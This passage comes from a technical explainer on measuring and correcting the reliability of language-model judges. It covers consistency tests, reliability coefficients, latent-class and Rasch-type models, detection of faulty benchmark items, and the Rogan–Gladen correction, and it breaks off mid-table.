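Logical-consistency tests are harder to pass than repeatability tests because the input changes between verdicts. A judge that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when the order is reversed. A judge with a strong position bias fails this test, however repeatable its verdicts are. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

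Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE on these two rules. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. SAGE then calculates two scores:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the two orders give inconsistent verdicts.
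- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judge models, including these three, and recruited 20 graduate-level annotators to compare answers for a sample of 50 questions.

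| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures measure disagreement between people rather than self-consistency. The models' figures measure how often the same judge gives conflicting verdicts.

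For the models, TOV adds little information beyond IPI. Each inconsistent pair requires at least one change, so TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, that minimum is 3.75, and its TOV is 4.08. Nearly all of its measured inconsistency therefore comes from swapping the order rather than from circular preferences.

SAGE is useful for comparing judges. Across the 13 models, its scores had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two benchmarks that have gold labels. But these models ranged from weak to strong, so the result is weaker evidence that SAGE can help choose between two similar judges. The correlations also don't give the error rate that corresponds to a particular SAGE score.

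TOV sets a minimum error rate if the true verdicts form a consistent ranking. At least 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per hard question, or 14%, must then be wrong. TOV doesn't set a maximum. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself, so it would score a perfect zero on both measures even if the longer answers were usually worse.

The same caution applies to fixes that make judges more consistent. Feng and colleagues lowered IPI by 16.1% by having judges write one set of criteria for each question and reuse it for every pair. If those criteria are wrong, the judge will use the same wrong criteria every time.

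A consistency test should therefore include changes that ought to alter the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both invariance to irrelevant changes and sensitivity to real changes in quality. Judges selected for an invariance of at least 0.90 scored 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity. The near misses described among the control cases test for the same weakness.

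### What a reliability coefficient measures

Educational testing offers a way to calculate reliability from a single set of marks. If students who do well on one part of a test also tend to do well on the others, their total scores would probably be similar on another test of the same kind. For parts marked yes or no, the usual measure is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. With K parts, p_j the share of responses that pass part j, and s² the variance of the total scores,

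KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²]

If the parts are unrelated, the two variances in the fraction are equal and the coefficient is 0. If each response either passes every part or fails every part, the coefficient is 1.

A judge that checks responses against a list of criteria produces this kind of data. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu tested whether the coefficient measures the judge's reliability, using 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims. Zhu chose which claims each answer contained, so the gold labels had no annotation errors.

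Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 on these verdicts and 0.523 on the gold labels. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20 as Haiku, which wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing claims.

The value of 0.52 comes from how Zhu built the answers. On the gold labels, the average correlation between two claims on a checklist was 0.098. The Spearman–Brown formula for ten such claims gives

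10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same expected share of correct claims, and 0.68 when that share ranged from 10% to 90%. A judge with a 20% error rate on widely varying answers had about the same KR-20 (0.457) as one with a 10% error rate on more similar answers (0.451).

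If every system fails most of the criteria on a hard benchmark, the responses differ little in quality, and KR-20 can be low even with a perfect judge. A team that blamed the judge for the low coefficient would be mistaking a hard benchmark for a weak judge.

Judge errors can also raise KR-20. Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain answers and questions; if they had been independent, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. When a judge is too generous about several claims in the same answer, the effect on the formula is the same as if the answer were good. The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 is therefore partly a coincidence, and with only 13 questions left in the analysis, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.07 either way. The experiment used only one judge, but the formula has no separate term for judge errors, whichever judge is used.

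Zhu recommends also calculating every such coefficient on the gold labels, to show what an error-free judge would score on the same responses. Two other coefficients look like measures of accuracy but failed this check. On gold labels, where accuracy is 100% by definition, one ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85. The check also shows why a fixed pass mark is risky. Zhu cites a paper that treats a related coefficient below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, but on these answers a perfect judge would score below 0.7 on KR-20.

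The check needs gold labels, so it still requires experts. A team that has these labels can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly. A team without them can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the verdicts change, but this again tests stability rather than accuracy.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Comparing several judges seems more promising, because judges that make different mistakes will disagree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Its example is a patient's medical record, but the method works for any set of judges that grade the same responses.

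The model assumes that each response is either correct or incorrect, and that each judge has its own sensitivity and specificity. It also assumes that, once we know whether a response is correct, one judge's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. For judges A, B and C, the share of responses that all three accept is then

θ·q1_A·q1_B·q1_C + (1 − θ)(1 − q0_A)(1 − q0_B)(1 − q0_C)

Each of the other seven vote patterns has a similar equation. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so only seven of the equations are independent. There are also seven unknowns (θ and two error rates for each judge), so three judges are just enough to solve for them.

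The computer finds the values by repeated estimation:

1. Start with a guess at the probability that each response is correct, such as the share of judges that accepted it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate θ and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each response is correct, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate.
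4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" fits the votes equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

In the simplest case, every judge has the same accuracy a on both correct and incorrect responses. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

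A = a² + (1 − a)²

If each pair of judges agrees 68% of the time, each judge's estimated accuracy, a, is 0.80, because 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. In general, a = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is the agreement rate. If agreement rises to 90%, the estimated accuracy rises to 95%.

But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three judges accept fluent answers instead of correct ones. Each recognises fluency 95% of the time, with independent errors, so each pair still agrees 90% of the time. If fluency matches correctness in only 61% of responses, each judge is right just 60% of the time. On 1,000 responses, half of them fluent, the votes would be:

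| Votes | Responses | Majority right, according to the model | Majority actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 850 | 850 | 520 |
| Two against one | 150 | 142 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 992 | 610 |

The model fits these votes perfectly and correctly finds a hidden property that explains them, but that property is fluency, and nothing in the votes shows this. Adding more judges that also vote by fluency would not help. Measures of disagreement have the same limitation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a unanimous panel gets the same score on such a measure whether it is right or wrong.

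Medical researchers use similar models for diagnostic tests and face the same problem, for instance when two tests measure the same biomarker. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independent errors biases the estimates, but that they were still much better than those obtained by treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. The model can therefore improve on trusting a single judge, but its estimates depend on how different the judges' errors are.

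### How often judges share errors

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gold label for each of 1,000 items was the most common answer from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

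k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

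Some of this overlap comes from ambiguous items, where the most common human answer is a weak standard. Only 179 of the items had an answer that at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on. Even on those, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On RewardBench, which has clearer labels, they were equivalent to 2.0, and the best judge scored higher (95.5%) than the panel (92.7%).

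*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with different designs make different mistakes. It compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, each with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of human-labelled responses. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

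The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each graded set, 84 in total, and looked at the language models' 252 verdicts on the same cases. High agreement could simply mean that all the judges score a little low, so as a baseline the researchers calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its confident errors | Expected from the baseline |
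|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

These are extreme cases, since other models are most likely to share a model's most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeat rate exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 points on six sets and by 9 points on the seventh. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed.

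The exception was ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, where the language models did not repeat the Decider's confident errors more often than expected. The Decider matched the human labels on 47.1% of the criteria there, while Jev and the three language models matched 13.4% to 29.8%. Replacing Jev with the Decider lowered the judges' average agreement with each other from 0.38 to 0.34 (QWK) but raised their agreement with the human labels from 0.18 to 0.25. A team that chose its panel only by how well the judges agreed with each other would therefore have kept Jev, the less accurate judge.

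### Where agreement does track human judgment

Agreement among judges is better evidence on some tasks than on others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. They treated two of the criteria, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. The third, task quality, measured whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check.

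The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people. The last column gives the judge–human correlation we would expect if judges and people all measured the same quality with independent errors. It is the square root of the product of the judge–judge and human–human correlations.

| Criterion | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Expected judge–human |
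|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.50 |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but judge–human agreement was only 58% and 66% of the human level. Noisy human ratings can't explain this, because the expected level of agreement already allows for noise. The judges must have shared some standard that the people did not. On task quality, judge–human agreement reached 88% of the human level, much closer to what we would expect if both groups measured the same thing. The comparison includes only one checkable criterion, although Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern in all three subject areas they tested.

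Averaging several judges helps mainly by removing the errors they don't share. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters, compared with about 0.38 for the average of all five judges and 0.43 for a third human rater. The researchers projected that no number of similar judges would match the third rater on either subjective criterion. On task quality, two judges were enough to match that rater.

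Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, on four of the six graded sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the human labels at least as well as individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters. The judges agreed even more closely with one another, but this doesn't mean they graded those sets badly, since the human labels were noisy. Identifying these four sets still required human ratings.

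### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement among judges is stronger evidence than agreement. If a response has a single true label and two judges give it different yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of such responses, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one judge is wrong on 10% or more. This holds whether or not their errors are independent.

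*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The method goes through every possible count of each true label and checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they never could, at least one must fall short. In an example with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, it proved that GPT-4 and a panel of human graders could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict. The method can't identify which judge is at fault, and it gives no alarm when all the judges make the same mistake.

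The same argument applies to scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 12.8 points apart on *EUDAIMONIA*, so at least one of them must have been off by 6.4 points or more.

### Recovering a ranking without gold labels

A team that only wants to know which system is best needs less information. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when the judge's scores alone are enough, assuming an unlimited number of responses. They proved that yes-or-no verdicts give the true ranking if the judge has the same error rates for every system and accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. This follows from the straight-line formula in the first section. Even then, the team can't in general recover the true scores, however many judges it uses.

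With three or more possible marks, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives marks of 1, 2 or 3 to 100 responses from each of two systems:

| | Mark of 1 | Mark of 2 | Mark of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |
| System B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.9 |

If the judge is perfect, A is better. But perhaps the judge gives a 2 to half of the responses that deserve a 3. Then B's 30 marks of 3 and 30 marks of 2 could all belong to responses that deserved a 3, which would raise its true average to 2.2. A received no marks of 3, so its average would stay at 2.0, and B would be better. Both explanations fit the marks exactly, and in both the judge treats the two systems alike. Grading more responses would not show which is true.

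Vossler and colleagues suggest stating assumptions about the judge as probabilities, then varying them to see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking holds under every plausible assumption about how the judge gives top marks, the team can trust it without knowing the true scores.

Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem with top marks, but the guarantee still depends on the judge having equal error rates across systems. Real judges' error rates can differ widely between systems, as GPT-6 Sol's did between coding agents in Li's study. Li could detect the difference only because test results showed which patches had failed.

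## Can a statistical model separate hard items from weak judges?

A question can be hard to answer but easy to judge. Every system may fail to factor a very large number, yet a program can check a proposed answer by multiplication. Other tasks, such as summarizing a news article in one paragraph, are easy to attempt but hard to judge. The Dawid–Skene model leaves out both kinds of difficulty because it assumes that each judge's error rates stay the same across responses. Educational testing has models that include difficulty, and some also include the judge. These may seem able to show whether a low score comes from hard items or a harsh judge.

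### Ability, difficulty and severity

The simplest of these models, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each system a number for its ability, B, and each item a number for its difficulty, D. The probability P of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = B − D

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 when P is 50%, 1 when P is 73%, and 2 when P is 88%. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

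The Rasch model treats the verdicts as correct, so a harsh judge makes every item look more difficult. The many-facet Rasch model adds a term for the judge. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* describes its use in tests where several raters mark examinees' work on several tasks. With C for the judge's severity, and P now the probability that the judge accepts the response, the yes-or-no version is

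ln[P / (1 − P)] = B − D − C

| System's ability (B) | Item's difficulty (D) | Judge 1 accepts (C = 0) | Judge 2 accepts (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 12% | 5% |

Judge 2 is stricter by the same amount on the log-odds scale in every row, though the gap in percentage points ranges from 7 to 23. The two middle rows are identical, so a single acceptance rate isn't enough to tell a strong system on a hard item from a weak system on an easy one. Comparing all the rows separates the two cases, because the strong system does better on both items and both systems do worse on the hard one.

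### Judges need to grade the same responses

The model can estimate the difference between two judges only if they grade some of the same responses, or if other judges and responses link them indirectly. Suppose Judge 1 grades one system on one set of items, and Judge 2 grades another system on another set. The gap between the scores could then come from the systems, the items or the judges. *Subset connectedness*, from the documentation for Winsteps, a program that fits these models, explains that in such cases the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

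An analyst can force an answer by adding an assumption, but the assumption then determines the result. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes a case where each group of candidates answers a different prompt. If the analyst assumes that the groups are equally able on average, any difference in their scores counts as a difference in the prompts' difficulty. According to *Judging Plans and Facets*, ordinary raw scores also depend on an assumption, namely that all judges are equally severe.

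Even a large set of marks can lack the necessary links. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* fitted the model to 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors. The full data linked all the examiners, but the marks from one pair of exam sittings fell into 19 unconnected groups. A testing programme can create links deliberately. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, every rater of a spoken-English test scored the same six recordings on top of the normal workload, and even smaller shared sets gave at least a minimal connection. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) notes that the accuracy of links between tests depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the tests share.

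Judge models are cheap enough that every judge can grade every response within one benchmark. Strict judging is more likely to be mistaken for hard items when comparing benchmarks. If a stricter judge grades this year's benchmark than graded last year's, the new items will look harder, even if the same systems take both. The team can estimate the difference in strictness by having each judge grade a sample of responses from the other benchmark.

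### Severity that all the judges share

Overlap shows how severe the judges are relative to each other, but not how severe they are as a group. Adding 2 to both judges' severity in the table above and subtracting 2 from both items' difficulty would leave every acceptance rate unchanged, because the two changes cancel in B − D − C. The same verdicts could therefore come from fair judges grading hard items or harsh judges grading easy ones.

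These two explanations lead to very different estimates of how good the systems are. If the judges are as the table describes, a judge with zero severity would accept 50% of the strong system's answers to the harder item. If both judges are harsher by 2, a judge with zero severity would accept 88%. Adding more systems, items or judges from the same harsh group would not show which explanation is right, because the same cancellation occurs in a table of any size. Programs usually set the average severity to zero to get a single solution. This is a convention, so a reported average of zero is not evidence that the judges are fair.

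The team has to supply the missing information by fixing a value from outside the table, called an anchor. For example, experts can grade some of the same responses, and the team can set the experts' severity to zero. Suppose the experts accept 88% of the strong system's answers to the harder item, while Judge 1 accepts 50%. The gap is 2 on the log-odds scale, so Judge 1's severity is 2 and the item's difficulty is 0.

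Even an anchored severity is an average, so it can't describe a judge that treats systems as differently as GPT-6 Sol did in Li's study.

### GLAD and responses that are hard to judge

Severity measures how readily a judge accepts responses, not whether it accepts the right ones. A model called GLAD estimates how skilled each labeller is and how hard each case is to label. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for people sorting images into two categories, but the labellers can also be programs. In AI grading, the labellers would be judges and the images would be responses. GLAD's "difficulty" is therefore how hard a response is to judge, whereas difficulty in the Rasch model is how hard an item is to answer.

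For a labeller with skill α and an image with difficulty 1/β,

P(the label is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A labeller with skill α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an image with β = 1, and 62% of the time on a harder image with β = 0.25. A labeller with zero skill is right half the time on every image. A labeller with negative skill tends to give the wrong label, perhaps after misreading an instruction, and GLAD can reverse that person's labels. Like the Dawid–Skene method, GLAD needs no true labels and finds all these values by repeated estimation.

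Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online workers had sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. In a simulation with easy and hard images, its error rate was 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. GLAD did better because it could give more weight to a few skilled labellers when they were outvoted on hard images.

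These gains depend on the model's assumptions. Like Dawid–Skene, GLAD assumes that labellers make independent errors, though it allows for mistakes being more common on hard images. It also gives each labeller only one skill value, so it can't represent a judge that recognises correct answers well but wrong answers badly.

In GLAD, every labeller's chance of being right moves towards 50% as an image gets harder, but it never falls below 50% for anyone with positive skill. The model therefore cannot represent a response that misleads competent judges. If nine of ten equally skilled judges accept a fluent wrong answer, GLAD estimates that the answer is correct and fairly easy to judge.

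Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* that GLAD's difficulty also differs from the usual kind, because it multiplies ability instead of being subtracted from it. They fitted Rasch-type models to six datasets without the true labels and compared the results with fits that used the labels. The two sets of estimates agreed well on annotators' ability in all but one dataset, but less consistently on item difficulty. The additional item properties in more complex models were even harder to recover.

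That success is limited to cases where most initial labels are right. The method starts from the majority vote, which was correct on between 70% and 99% of items in the six datasets. If judges share a bias on many responses, the method starts from the wrong labels. Whitehill and colleagues suggest holding the labels fixed for any images whose true category is known. For AI judges, the equivalent would be adding control cases or expert-labelled responses.

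### Do people and judge models find the same responses hard?

If people and judge models struggled with the same responses, a team could use disagreement among the models to find responses that people find hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using SummEval's 1,600 news summaries. It compared the dataset's three experts and five crowdworkers with 17 open judge models of up to 14 billion parameters, all scoring on the same 1-to-5 scales.

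They fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each panel separately. For a score of c or c + 1,

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold

The threshold is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up. The criterion's severity accounts for high scores being harder to get on, say, coherence than on fluency.

The fitted model predicts an average score for each rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues define "residual hardness" as the average distance between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts scores of 3.6, 3.9 and 3.2 from three raters, who actually give 5, 2 and 3. The distances are 1.4, 1.9 and 0.2, so residual hardness is about 1.2. A poor summary isn't hard to rate by this measure if the raters give it the low scores the model predicts.

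The two panels' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.145 across the 6,400 pairs of summary and criterion. Reruns with larger judges and without the crowdworkers gave these rank correlations:

| Human raters | Judge models | Quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All eight | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
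| Three experts | Seven with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Removing the crowdworkers greatly improved agreement on quality. This fits Narayanan's finding that the crowdworkers' scores did not distinguish the systems that wrote the summaries. But neither change made the two panels agree much better about which summaries were hard to rate.

To compare the four criteria, Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that panel.

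| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency means that the article supports the summary's claims. It may have been hard for the models because they had to check facts against the article, while the human raters may have applied more varied standards to coherence. The gap on consistency was still 26 points when the researchers compared only the experts with the larger models. These percentages are relative to each panel's own median, so they don't show that the models made more errors on consistency than people did.

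Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness can reflect disagreement among raters, or patterns in the scores that the Rasch model leaves out, as well as difficulty. It tracked disagreement much more closely for the human panel than for the model panel, so the same number may mean different things in the two panels. An average over eight people, let alone three, is also noisy, and noise lowers correlations. The true overlap between the panels is therefore probably larger than 0.1, though the data don't show by how much.

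The result still matters for anyone who wants to correct a judge by subtracting its severity, because that removes the judge's average harshness but leaves its errors on particular responses. It is also hard to predict which responses those will be. Cong and colleagues used features such as length and vocabulary to try to identify the cases that were hard only for the models. Their predictor ranked such a case above another one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

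### Items that stronger systems fail more often

These statistics can also help identify individual items that behave strangely. Strong systems should succeed more often than weak ones on a sound item, so an item that strong systems fail more often may have a wrong answer key.

Suppose a four-option question has the wrong option marked correct. One system identifies the correct answer 90% of the time and otherwise guesses among all four options, so it picks the option marked correct 2.5% of the time. A weaker system that always guesses picks that option 25% of the time, so it gets ten times as much credit.

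The ordinary Rasch model can't describe an item on which greater ability lowers the chance of success, because it assumes that greater ability always raises it. The two-parameter model multiplies ability minus difficulty (B − D) by a third number, the item's *discrimination*, which is negative for such an item. A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation between passing the item and the score on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated this correlation for 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It was 0.84 for one question and near zero or negative for others.

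A negative discrimination value doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) found negative discrimination in four of 41 Atari games. One was *Tennis*, where an agent can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A simple agent could therefore beat a better one that tries to play, even though the program counts the points correctly.

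Truong and colleagues used this idea to search nine benchmarks for faulty questions. Benchmarks commonly summarise a system by its average score. They prove that if this score captures everything the benchmark measures about a system, the Rasch model must hold and no two questions can be negatively correlated. For each benchmark, they ranked the questions by their average correlation with the others, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a clear fault.

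Some of the faults were in the grading. In one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimals. In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, a prompt in heavy slang asked for a story that stereotypes a woman, whom it called a "bird". Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks than models that understood the request.

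The hit rate is less impressive where faults are common. When Truong and colleagues had people check the first 100 questions of GSM8K, about 30% were invalid, nearly all because of grading errors. A random pick of 50 would therefore include about 15 invalid questions. The method also needs results from many different models, and its hit rate rose as the researchers added more. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than most new benchmarks have.

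Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tried to improve the ranking with a new measure, the signed isotonic R². For each pair of items, it is the share of the variation in one item that a steadily rising function of the other can explain, with a sign for the direction of the relationship. For items marked right or wrong, it is close to a squared correlation that keeps the correlation's original sign. An item's score is the average of this measure over all the other items, and reviewers check the lowest-scoring items first.

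The table shows how often each measure ranked a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Measure | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Correlation with the score on all other items | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
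| Difficulty alone | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

The new measure was clearly better than an item's correlation with the rest of the test only on high-school mathematics. The comparison may also favour measures based on correlation, because some of the known bad items came from Truong and colleagues' review, which used correlation to choose which items to examine. Still, difficulty alone was much less useful than any other measure, so a low pass rate is a poor reason to suspect an item.

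Hardy and colleagues stress that their measure flags suspicious items but doesn't show what is wrong with them. A wrong key, a grading bug, ambiguous wording and a question that tests an unrelated skill can all produce the same low value. These methods also miss a judge that is equally harsh on every item. If the judge rejects 60% of correct answers at random, strong systems still pass each item more often than weak ones, so the correlations shrink but stay positive.

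### Items that every system fails

All these item statistics depend on differences between systems, so they stop working when every system fails an item. The item's column in the results table then contains only zeros, so it has no variance and its correlation with anything else is zero divided by zero. The Rasch model doesn't work either. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* explains that a person who gets everything right has an infinite estimated ability, and in the same way an item that everyone fails has an infinite estimated difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to drop seven Atari games because no system reached human level on them, and an eighth because every system did.

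Hardy and colleagues' method sets the coefficient to zero in such cases. This puts the item below most sound items and above those with negative values, whether it is broken or just very hard. A single success doesn't help much either, because one lucky guess can decide whether the item looks sound or faulty. If only one of 80 systems passes an item, the item's correlation with overall scores is about 0.2 when that system's overall score is two standard deviations above the average, and about −0.2 when it is two below.

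Wrong keys are especially hard to detect on questions with free-form answers. On a multiple-choice test, weak systems sometimes pick the wrong option that the key marks as correct, which produces the negative correlation. On a free-form question, a system is very unlikely to match the key's wrong formula by chance, so strong and weak systems all fail. A later system may pass an item that was merely hard, but better systems will probably keep failing an item with a wrong free-form key until someone works out the answer independently.

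## Can scores from a weak judge be corrected?

A team that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the judge's scores. The pass-rate formula gives the expected score for a given true accuracy, so the team can put in the observed score and solve for the true accuracy. The corrected score is less precise than the raw one, and with a poor judge it is so imprecise that the team would do better to use its expert labels alone.

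### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Written as a straight line, the pass-rate formula is

p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ

Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to models used as judges.

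Suppose a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 accepts 480 of 1,000 responses. With this judge, a system that gets nothing right scores 30% and a system that gets everything right scores 90%. A score of 48% is 18 points above the bottom of that 60-point range, so the true accuracy is 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%.

The team only has estimates of p, q0 and q1, and an error in any of them changes the answer. If the specificity estimate is one point too high, for example, θ comes out too high by (1 − θ) / (q0 + q1 − 1), which is 1.2 points here. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of error into an approximate variance, where n is the number of judged responses and m1 and m0 are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses that experts labelled:

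Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

With 100 labels of each kind, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00025, 0.00103 and 0.00008. Their sum divided by 0.6² is 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.1 points. The corrected score is 30%, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. The usual margin for the raw score would have been only 3 points, but the raw score is 18 points too high.

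Three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity term, because most of the responses are wrong and the judge accepts many of them. Grading more responses would hardly help, since the margin would still be 11 points even with an unlimited number.

The correction can also produce impossible values. If the same judge gave a system 25%, the formula would return −8%, which Lee and colleagues' program would report as 0. A result slightly below 0% or above 100% may be due to chance, but large or frequent deviations outside that range suggest that the error rates don't apply to these responses. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the formula to judges' accuracy in comparing pairs of responses, and 30 of the 35 corrected values were above 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%. The paper treats these values as a sign that the correction had failed,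 not as estimates.

### Why a judge near chance can't be rescued

When q1 = q0 = 0.6, the pass rate rises only from 40% to 60% as true accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. Each point of error in the pass rate therefore becomes five points of error in the corrected score. At q1 = q0 = 0.5, every system has an expected pass rate of 50%, and the formula divides by zero.

The table shows the margin for a system with a true accuracy of 30%, again with 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each kind.

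| Sensitivity and specificity | Expected score | Margin after correction |
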